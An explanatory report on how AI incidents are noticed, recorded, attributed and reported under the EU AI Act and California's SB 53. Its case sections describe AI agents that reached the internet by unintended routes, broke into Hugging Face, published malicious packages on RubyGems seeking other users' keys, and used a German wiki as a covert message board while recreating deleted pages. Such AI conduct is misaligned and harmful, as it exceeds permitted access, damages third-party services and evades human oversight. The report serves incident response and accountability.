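# AI incidents first seen by deployers, cloud providers and users

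## Who sees AI incidents first and who must report them

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that on 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in by an AI agent. OpenAI's models had carried out the break-in, and OpenAI was already investigating it, but the company realised only on 20 July that this was the event Hugging Face had disclosed.

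An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes harm. Legislators have begun to require companies to report the worst incidents to a public body. The two most important laws here are the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. Reportable events are called serious incidents under the AI Act and critical safety incidents under SB 53. Both laws put the main duty to report on the company that trained the model or that sells the system under its own name. But the harm tends to occur elsewhere, such as in a hospital or a bank account, and the person who notices it is often an outside observer. An outside observer is anyone other than the model's developer who sees the incident, such as a business using the system, a hosting company, a customer, a victim or a researcher.

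### From the developer to the person affected

Several parties can stand between the company that trains a model and the person the model harms. In hiring, for example, a developer trains a large language model, and a cloud company runs it on its servers and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a program that ranks job applications, an employer buys the program, and a recruiter works through the ranked list. An applicant near the bottom who never hears back has not used the system and may not know that it exists.

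The AI Act has its own terms for these roles. A provider places a system or model on the market under its own name, so the developer is the provider of the model and the software firm is the provider of the hiring tool. The software firm is also a downstream provider, because it builds on another company's model. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The model is a general-purpose AI model, able to do many tasks, and the hiring tool is a high-risk AI system, because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use.

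One company can hold several positions at once, as when a developer sells its own chatbot and runs it on its own servers. A company's position can also change. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 84*, a distributor or another party in the chain can become the provider, for instance by putting its own name on a high-risk system that someone else made.

| Position | What it can see | What it cannot see | Duty to report |
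|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model internals and test results; traffic, account data and outputs where it serves the model itself | What people do with the outputs; most consequences; use on other companies' servers | EU: serious incidents, if the model is in the systemic-risk class. California: critical safety incidents, if it is a frontier model |
| Cloud host | Customer accounts, payments, volume of traffic; prompts and outputs only as far as its contracts allow | How the developer trained the model; the purpose of a customer's use; consequences | None as a host under either law |
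| Application builder | Its own instructions to the model, its logs, outputs, customer accounts | Model internals; most consequences | EU: serious incidents, as provider of a high-risk system. California: none, unless it trained a frontier model |
| Deploying organisation | Outputs, staff decisions, complaints, many consequences | Model internals; often which model is inside; the same failure at other customers | EU: must tell the provider and the authority, for a high-risk system. California: none |
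| User | Own prompts, the outputs on the screen, some consequences | Logs, model version, other people's cases | None; may report |
| Affected bystander | The consequence | Nearly everything else, sometimes including that an AI system was involved | None; may report |

Some of the EU duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal), postponed the rules that class systems as high-risk and many of the duties attached to that class. These rules and duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

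### What counts as reportable

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms: death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for the hiring tool because a recruiter makes the final decision. If the tool marks down older applicants and the employer follows its ranking, it is at least arguable that the tool indirectly led to a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Omnibus did not change this definition.

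California's definition is much narrower. It covers only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers.)
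- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The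 law excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

A biased hiring tool can therefore never produce a critical safety incident, however many people it rejects. Of the four kinds of event, only the last requires no harm, and the developer's own staff are by far the most likely to notice it. So when an outside observer in California sees a reportable event, it will usually involve an injury or a disaster.

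New York's RAISE Act also uses California's definition, as noted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of how laws, databases and companies handle AI incidents. An earlier version of the law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. None of the three laws defines "incident" on its own, and other bodies use the word differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts only events that led to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts alleged harms and "near harm".

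Incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and misuse are easy to confuse, but a hospital that uses an AI system to suggest drug doses could encounter all four. If the system suggests ten times the right dose and a patient falls gravely ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist notices the error and corrects it, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not. If a researcher discovers that hidden text in a patient's file can change the suggested dose, that is a vulnerability, a weakness that may never hurt anyone. Misuse is using a working system for a harmful purpose, such as a nurse asking it for a dose that would kill a relative without leaving traces. Misuse can cause an incident, so the same event can be both.

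The pharmacist's near miss falls outside both the EU and California definitions. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that no widely adopted equivalent exists for AI. They also leave open whether a failure that recurs across deployments counts as one incident or as one per deployment. The choice matters for outside observers such as employers, who each see only their own applicants. A pattern that looks too small to report at any one employer may be large across all of them.

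### Why the developer or provider owes the report

The EU and California chose to place the main reporting duty on one party rather than asking everyone in the chain to report, and the official texts give the reasons fairly openly.

Accountability is one of them. *Recital 79 Specification of the provider*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the AI Act's articles, published on ai-act-law.eu, says that a specific person or company should take responsibility for putting a high-risk system on the market, whether or not it designed or developed the system. An authority then knows whom to contact before anyone has worked out which component failed.

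The provider can also change the product. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page gives this as a reason for making providers monitor their systems after sale, so that they can learn from experience and correct faults in time. The copy of the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that providers should have a system for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists aims including early detection of risks, quick action, accountability and public trust.

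In California the argument was more about a lack of information. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. They recommended a system for reporting adverse events because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome, and they expected that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks such reports uncovered. In SB 53, the legislature similarly found that developers had been publishing safety information voluntarily, but that not all of them did so consistently or sufficiently, and that the government needed to learn promptly of dangerous capabilities as they emerged. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

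There are practical reasons not to spread the duty more widely. More reports mean more work for those who write them and for the authority that reads them, particularly if officials must review each one by hand, as Sidhu and colleagues observe. A recruiter or a patient could also say little about why a model failed.

These are decent reasons, but they all assume that the responsible party learns of the event. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If the developer never learns of the incident, the deadline never starts. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, are under some pressure to look for incidents because they must publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents.

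Both laws also provide ways for information about incidents to reach developers or authorities. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a way for people to contact it, and requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to open a reporting channel that the public can use. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The AI Act relies on the provider's own monitoring and on the deployer's duty to pass on what it finds.

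The European rules leave gaps in what system providers and model developers learn about incidents. Recital 155 exempts the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement deployers from the provider's monitoring, so a company that sells a high-risk system to the police is responsible for a product whose use it can only partly monitor. Article 25 requires the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system built on it to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give, and the Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. The agreement is meant to help the provider comply with the Act, and the paragraph does not require the provider to report harm to the model's developer.

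### How monitoring is divided in practice

How often the responsible party learns of an event depends on who monitors what. Sidhu and colleagues find that laws and standards mostly assign monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system, and that each of these monitors whatever operational data it has. Signs of an incident are scattered across partner companies, cloud providers, downstream developers and applications, so no single party can see them all.

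Developers and other providers do a lot of automated monitoring. Filters and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into permitted and suspect, screen a model's inputs and outputs. Slower, more thorough classifiers then re-examine flagged exchanges, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for patterns that the faster checks missed. These methods cover far more than human staff could, but they also produce more alerts than people can comfortably check.

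They mainly examine text and usage. The hiring tool's output is a ranked list of names, which contains nothing for a harmful-content filter to catch. The bias appears only when somebody compares many lists with the people on them, and the harm appears in the applicant's life. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detecting harms this diffuse may depend entirely on reports from the people affected, such as a bug report to the deployer, a complaint to the police or a story in the press.

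A 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of production incidents in generative AI cloud services found that humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. A production incident is a fault in a live service, so the figure does not measure harm to people. If anything, monitors probably catch a smaller share of such harm, because a service fault at least happens on equipment that the operator controls.

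Sidhu and colleagues also read the published safety policies of eleven AI companies. Eight clearly describe a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and six clearly describe a channel for reporting problems. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, explicitly cover downstream attribution, the tracing of outputs or events in other companies' products back to the model. The companies may do more internally than they publish, but an outsider deciding whom to contact can see only the public documents.

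Deployers are closer to the harm, but they may be unable to monitor what users enter into a system, and logging more of it would raise privacy problems. Sidhu and colleagues call the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap, and they list how to divide responsibility among the parties as an unsolved problem. They add that there is little research on how to help members of the public without technical knowledge report incidents voluntarily.

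### Models with downloadable weights

A developer learns how its model is used mostly from prompts and answers that pass through servers it controls or can access. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy the files, run the model on their own machines and alter it with further training, and no prompts, outputs or account records go back to the developer. The developer also has no filter on this use, has no customer accounts to suspend, and cannot recall a faulty version from people who already have a copy.

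Defenders also value being able to run a model privately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company analysed its attacker's logs on its own infrastructure with GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and lists as a benefit that none of the attacker's data left that infrastructure. GLM-5.2's developer could not see this work through the model, and could not have seen an attack run the same way.

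Reporting duties fit open-weight models poorly. SB 53 applies to whoever trained a frontier model, whether or not the weights are public, but the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and developers of open-weight models have to hear about incidents from others. For models below the 10^26 threshold, the law only encourages developers to report. According to the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the EU rule on written agreements between suppliers and providers exempts free and open-source components but still covers general-purpose models. However, a developer whose model anyone can download may not know who has built on it and therefore needs an agreement.

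NVIDIA's published framework, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, describes watermarks that its models embed in their outputs so that other people can detect and trace them. Someone who has a harmful image or text can use the watermark to identify which model produced it, unless whoever ran the model disabled the watermark. The developer finds out only if that person contacts them.

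## Recording an incident and identifying the AI system behind it

An outside observer who notices a problem has to limit the harm, save the evidence, work out whether an AI system played a part, and establish which system caused the event and whose it was, roughly in that order. The last step is called attribution. At RubyGems, a public software registry, attribution took four months in 2026 and succeeded largely because much of the evidence was public.

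### Limiting the harm and saving the evidence

Stopping the harm comes before saving evidence. If an AI system has suggested ten times the right dose, the hospital first treats the patient and stops using the system for dosing, then saves the logs. But there are often several ways to stop a system, and some destroy records. Suspending an account, switching off a feature or disconnecting a server from the network usually leaves the records intact, while deleting the account, reinstalling the server or accepting the vendor's latest update may erase them.

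Evidence also disappears on its own. Services overwrite old log entries, chat histories expire, and vendors replace models with little notice. Some developers agree by contract not to store a business customer's prompts or outputs, so the customer's copy may be the only one. The observer should therefore export logs and conversations in their original format within the first hours and keep one copy unedited. The observer can also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the contents change, to help show later that the copy is unaltered. Screenshots that include the page address and the time are a useful backup, but they usually omit the identifiers that software attaches to a request.

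Sexual images of children are an exception. Copying them is a crime in many countries, so the observer should note the address and the time and call the police.

A later investigator is likely to ask for the following:

| What to record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| When the event started, when it ended and when someone noticed it, with the time zone | Investigators match these times against other organisations' logs |
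| Product, model name and exact version | A vendor may run several versions under one name; without the version, nobody can rerun the failure or tell which other customers had the same fault |
| Request, session and account identifiers | The developer can find one exchange among millions, and the observer may not have to send its contents |
| Prompts, attached files and complete outputs | They help to separate a failure on ordinary input from misuse, or from hidden text in a file that steered the model |
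| Instructions and settings that the application builder added | The fault may lie in the product around the model |
| An agent's actions: tools used, pages visited, files changed, messages sent | The agent's final answer may leave out what it did on the way |
| Network address and user-agent (the text with which a program identifies itself to a website) of any unknown visitor | They may be the only difference between a thief and the rightful account holder |
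| Who came to harm, how badly, and how the observer knows | Legal reporting thresholds depend on the harm |
| What the observer did in response, and when | Investigators could otherwise mistake the clean-up for part of the event |

Few observers can fill in every row. A patient, for example, may have only a printout and a rough idea of the time, but even that is more useful than a fuller account written from memory a month later.

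Recorded dates can easily be wrong if the time zone is missing. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) is dated 22 July on the RubyGems blog, but its own timeline gives 23 July as the day of publication, possibly because of time zones. A difference of a few hours can also mislead investigators about which of two systems acted first.

The same advisory shows why network addresses matter. It describes a fault that could give one user's access key to another person. RubyGems explains that its systems recorded every action under the name of the key's owner, whoever had used the key. Only the network address and the user-agent could show that someone else had used it.

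### How long to keep logs

Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs that they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers and the logs that they control. The Digital Omnibus postponed both duties.

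The six-month rule covers only logs that the deployer controls. A hospital that uses a dosing tool over the internet may hold almost no logs, so it should ask the vendor in writing, on the first day, to preserve them. Six months is also short for harms that emerge slowly. A rejected job applicant may need a year or more to learn that an AI system ranked the applications, let alone that it marked down older people. The rule also doesn't cover bystanders. The operator of a website damaged by someone else's AI agent is not a deployer and can decide how long to keep logs.

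The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and people can demand that it erase data about them. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. But the six-month minimum is itself subject to data-protection law, so an organisation should probably take legal advice before it cites a duty to keep records as a reason to refuse a deletion request.

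A deployer can reduce the conflict by copying only the log entries that concern the incident, restricting who may open them, and recording why it is keeping them and when it will review that decision. It can then delete everything else as usual. When the hospital contacts the developer, it can often start with the request identifier and withhold the patient's details until it knows the developer needs them.

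### Deciding whether an AI system was involved, and whose

When the observer knows that a product contains AI, the main question is whether the AI component or something else caused the harm. A wrong dose may come from a wrong body weight in the patient's record, which the saved input should show.

Events that arrive from outside, such as a break-in or a flood of messages, are harder to link to an AI system. Volume and speed suggest a machine, but simple scripts have sent spam for decades without AI. Text or code that a language model appears to have written is better evidence, though a person may still have chosen the target and given the orders. Programs that detect AI writing also make mistakes, both flagging human text and missing AI text. An observer who is unsure can record "AI suspected" and the reasons, so that someone can at least find the case again.

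An observer can be fairly sure that an AI system was responsible for an incident without knowing whose system it was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent in its July break-in days before it learned that the agent was OpenAI's. There may also be several parties to identify, because the developer, the application builder and the account holder may all be different. If the observer bought the product, the contract, the technical documentation or the vendor's support staff should identify the developer and the application builder. Asking the chatbot is unreliable, because application builders often instruct a model to use another name, and models sometimes wrongly identify themselves as a competitor's.

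### The RubyGems and wiki cases

RubyGems is a registry where programmers publish and download packages of reusable code for the language Ruby. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the first package from an OpenAI agent to 5 May 2026. Agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. The maintainers closed the registry to new users on 12 May. The next day they reported that the mass submissions had stopped and that they had removed more than 500 malicious packages, and they reopened sign-ups on 16 May. Existing users could install and publish packages throughout, according to *RubyGems May Attack* (Adlam). The agents returned with five packages on 26 and 27 May. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they published 83 more over three hours on 18 June.

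In May nobody publicly connected any of this with an AI developer. The maintainers described the traffic as a distributed denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a service with requests. The security company Socket examined a cluster of more than 150 packages that had collected meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Much of this material was already public, which puzzled Socket. It suggested the campaign might be spam, a trial version of a self-spreading program, an automated data collector using the registry for storage, or a test of how easily people could abuse a registry. The data collector was a good guess about what the packages did, but Socket did not suggest that an AI company's own agents might be behind them.

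The breakthrough came from another victim, DSEWiki, a largely dormant German programming website that anyone can edit. In Willison's timeline, agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, using the wiki as a message board. As the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, agents created backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

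The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published its account of the wiki case in early September. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. It disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, and said it had not reviewed the account before publication. Volunteers then searched for other traces left by agents and kept finding new sites, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes. Kitts and colleagues credit one of these volunteers, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, with first discovering that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems.

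Kitts and colleagues published their report on RubyGems on 11 September, 123 days after the flood began. They had spoken to the maintainers, but their analysis used only the packages, which were public. They had no access to the agents' written reasoning or any other OpenAI records.

Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and it classified them as entirely AI-generated. They acknowledge that this result does not link the packages to OpenAI. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai". These labels suggest a link to OpenAI, but anyone could have typed them, including an attacker who wanted to blame the company.

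The resemblance to the wiki case is harder to fake, because an impostor in May could hardly have imitated a pattern that nobody described until September. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers, who found that the agents that used RubyGems in June were retrieving 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Also, 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the researchers' report, finds the similarity in files and methods the most convincing clue, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

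The evidence is weaker for the May flood that closed the registry, because the 49 shared files connect the wiki only with the June packages. The May agents retrieved different files, mostly from British local government. The link to May therefore rests on the similar character of the files, the shared methods and the "oai" labels. This evidence is decent but circumstantial, and Constantin notes that the researchers say so themselves.

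OpenAI confirmed the same day that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", apparently as part of a training run, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The company said it could not confirm the more serious allegation, that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw to steal other users' access keys. It said it was in touch with RubyGems and would continue to investigate.

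Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, was more cautious about the source. Adlam reports that it could not establish from its own evidence who was behind the packages, and that it found no evidence that any attempt to steal keys had succeeded. Aaron Patterson, a Ruby core developer, found code in the packages that looked for another user's key and otherwise used a key already inside the package. A later upload therefore does not prove that a key had been stolen.

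It is unclear when OpenAI knew about the attack. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* that the Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison sees two possibilities, both bad: OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it knew and decided not to contact RubyGems. OpenAI's promise to keep investigating is compatible with both, though it perhaps fits the first slightly better.

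OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems incident to the European Commission either, a Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv on 18 September. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki case. The headline presents the missing RubyGems report as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. On the known facts, it is doubtful whether RubyGems qualifies, because sign-ups reopened after four days, the data were public, and nobody has shown that a key was stolen. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. The incident came to light through independent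 researchers.

### Making agents easier to trace

The researchers had to infer the source from traces the agents happened to leave. Several proposals would make identifying the source depend less on chance.

An agent could carry an identifier, like a car's number plate. It would give every website it uses a code identifying the company that runs it and a particular account or run, and the website would log the code. After an incident, the website would send the code to that company, which could look up the responsible customer without publishing the customer's name. The "oai" labels were an accidental and very poor version of this, since they did not identify a particular run.

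A plain identifier is only text, so whoever runs the agent can remove it or copy someone else's. With an open-weight model, there may be no company able to issue one, because the person running the model controls all the software around it. If a thief is using a stolen account, the identifier leads to the account's rightful owner, but it still helps the company suspend the account and examine what the thief did with it.

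Signed web requests make identifiers much harder to forge. The company that runs an AI agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the secret key to compute a signature from parts of each request, such as the destination and the time, and sends the signature with the request. The website checks the signature using the public key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, and an expiry time limits the reuse of old ones. A standard for this, HTTP Message Signatures, dates from 2024, and OpenAI began using it to sign its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

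A website can learn little from a missing signature, because ordinary visitors do not sign their requests either. A person running an open-weight model can leave requests unsigned, and requests from a stolen account carry a valid signature. Signatures also get lost when an agent works through somebody else's service. In May the agents used the servers of RubyDoc, a site that publishes documentation for Ruby packages, to fetch the council pages. Even if OpenAI had signed everything its agents sent, the councils would have seen requests from RubyDoc. An agent that reaches the internet by a route its developer did not intend may also bypass the software that adds the signatures.

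Under the remaining proposal, which does not require the agent to do anything, each developer would run a contact point for attribution queries. An outsider could send it times, network addresses, account names and samples of text or code. The developer would preserve the relevant logs while it searched its records of customers' use and of its own internal tests, then reply that the activity was its own, that it was not, or that it could not tell. The public contact details that SB 53 requires are a start, but that requirement does not oblige a developer to search its logs for anyone.

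This would probably have helped RubyGems more than identifiers or signatures, since the maintainers had thousands of samples to send. Someone would still have had to suspect an AI agent in May and read "oai" as a hint. An outsider without that hint would have to ask several developers and could not easily tell if one of them wrongly said no. The developer of an open-weight model would usually have no logs to search. With a stolen account, the developer might find the session but should not hand over the account holder's name, because that person is another victim. The contact point would also need to confirm that the person asking represents the affected service, or people could use it to find out what others do with their agents.

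### Common errors

When old logs have been overwritten, the remaining record usually begins abruptly, at the same age for every user. The fault behind RubyGems' leaked keys may have existed for most of nine years, but the logs covered only a recent period, so the absence of suspicious entries proved little. RubyGems cancelled all keys of the affected type instead of relying on the logs. After an unrelated dispute in 2025 over access to Ruby Central's systems, an independent security audit was inconclusive because important logs were no longer available.

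A missing model version in an incident report usually goes unnoticed until the vendor says it cannot reproduce the problem. The vendor has tested the current version, which may well behave correctly, so the original report looks like a mistake. If the product does not display a version, the observer can ask the vendor which one was running at the recorded time.

Filing an AI incident as ordinary cybercrime is a harder mistake to notice, because the response can look complete. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* attributed the May flood to "threat actors", the usual industry term for human attackers. That was reasonable at the time, and the response, which included removing the packages and limiting new accounts, made sense against any attacker. But the label gave nobody a reason to contact an AI developer, and the agents came back twice.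 A case is worth reviewing if the motive still makes no sense after the clean-up.

Errors can also enter later, when someone copies an incident into a database. The OECD's incident monitor has at least two entries on the wiki case, both with AI-written summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023. Someone counting incidents by year from these summaries would find two events, neither in 2026.

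## Notifying the provider and the authority under the EU AI Act

As of December 2026, hospitals, employers and other deployers do not yet have to report serious incidents under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 26(5), which will require these reports, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission published draft guidance on incident reporting on 26 September 2025 but does not seem to have published a final version. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may already require a report.

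Once Article 26(5) applies, a deployer will have to notify both the provider and a public authority. A common summary of the rule wrongly omits the authority.

### What applies in December 2026

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a legal blog post, gives the correct dates in its main text, but the timeline at the end is wrong by a year. It gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the duties for listed uses.

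The starting date of the provider's duty to report under Article 73 is less certain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 26 and the rules that class systems as high-risk. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions listed in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Formally, Article 73 has therefore applied since the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

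The Article 73 duty probably has no practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them do not apply yet. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For now, that exemption would cover any high-risk system on sale in December 2026. The Omnibus also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, which suggests that legislators did not think the duty was already in full use.

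A provider that wants to report voluntarily may have trouble finding the right office. Member states had until 2 August 2026 to set up their market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that will receive these reports. In July, Data Protection Report wrote that most member states were not on track and that the process could continue for years.

The guidance is late too. Article 73 gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue it, and even the draft missed that date by almost eight weeks. Companies could comment on the draft until 7 November 2025. Later that month, the Commission's Omnibus proposal still listed the guidance as under preparation. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins had expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The draft, the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), has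 blanks where examples and criteria should go. Its 24-hour limits and definitions, described below, could therefore still change.

### Two duties to notify

Paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) starts with routine monitoring. A deployer has to watch how the system performs, following the instructions for use, and pass relevant information to the provider. The provider needs this information because Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. The paragraph then creates two duties to notify, with different triggers:

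| | Suspected risk | Identified serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | An incident or malfunction has led to one of the harms in Article 3(49) |
| Whom to notify | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities |
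| How fast | Without undue delay | Immediately, which the Commission's draft defines as within 24 hours |
| Use of the system | The deployer must suspend it | No separate rule |

An importer brings a non-EU company's system onto the EU market, and a distributor is another company in the supply chain that makes the system available.

The suspected-risk duty applies even when no one is harmed. The near miss in which a pharmacist corrects a wrong dose is not a serious incident. But if the hospital was using the system as instructed, it now has reason to think the system endangers patients. It would have to notify the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. So the Act covers some near misses, but only if the deployer recognises them as signs of a continuing risk.

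The lack of a suspension rule for serious incidents rarely matters. An incident that has killed someone normally also gives the deployer reason to suspect a risk, so the deployer must suspend use as well as report the incident.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to inform the authorities of a serious incident in every case, and the Commission's draft repeats this. Yet even an official guide to incident reporting, from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says that the provider notifies the authority and the deployer does so only if it cannot contact the provider. Normally the deployer sends the authority a notice, for which the Act prescribes no form. If it cannot reach the provider, it must also take over the provider's full report and, as far as it can, the investigation.

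### Recognising a serious incident

To identify a serious incident, a deployer first has to judge whether the AI system caused the harm. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the system's failure is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The cause can be indirect, as in the draft's example of a recruitment system that rejects well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, where the employer considers only those who pass. A recruiter's final decision therefore does not break the causal link, at least if the final guidance keeps this example.

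The draft defines harm to health fairly broadly, including hospital admission, a longer hospital stay, temporary impairment of a body function and serious psychological illness. It is stricter about property damage, which counts only if it makes the property unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price.

The Commission proposes that infringements of fundamental rights be reportable only if they significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale", a condition that is not in the Act. The Commission reasonably wants to spare authorities many reports that need no action, but a deployer often cannot apply the test because it sees only its own cases. The deployer can still rely on the duty to report suspected risks, which has no such condition.

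The draft also excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use or from users' unexpected errors. Providers will probably invoke this exclusion often, since most failures of a tool that advises people also involve a person who followed the advice. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. The draft reduces the vagueness, but whether a system's fault or a user's mistake caused the harm will still have to be argued case by case.

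### When the provider does not answer

If a deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. The Act does not define when a provider counts as unreachable. The European Commission's draft gives one criterion, that the provider does not answer within 24 hours, and leaves a blank for others.

Many companies take fault reports through a ticket system that replies automatically, and the draft does not make clear whether such a reply counts as an answer. It also has no rule for weekends, or for a provider that replies after thirty hours, when the deployer has already taken over. A deployer can protect itself by using the contact address in the instructions for use, recording when it wrote, and asking for a reply from a named person.

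A deployer that takes over reporting from the provider also takes on the duties that follow the report. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authority. A deployer such as a hospital or an employer cannot examine the model, so for it these duties probably mean saving logs, describing the inputs and the harm, and suspending use.

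The provider must also inform the authority before making any change to the system during its investigation that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the draft, software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files can all count as such changes. A deployer standing in for the provider should therefore inform the authority before installing an update.

### The deadlines

In the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the general reporting limit is 15 days. It falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. In the draft, it must also be a serious incident for the 2-day limit to apply.

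These are maximum time limits. The report is generally due immediately after the provider establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. After a death, it is due as soon as the provider or deployer suspects a link. Either can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

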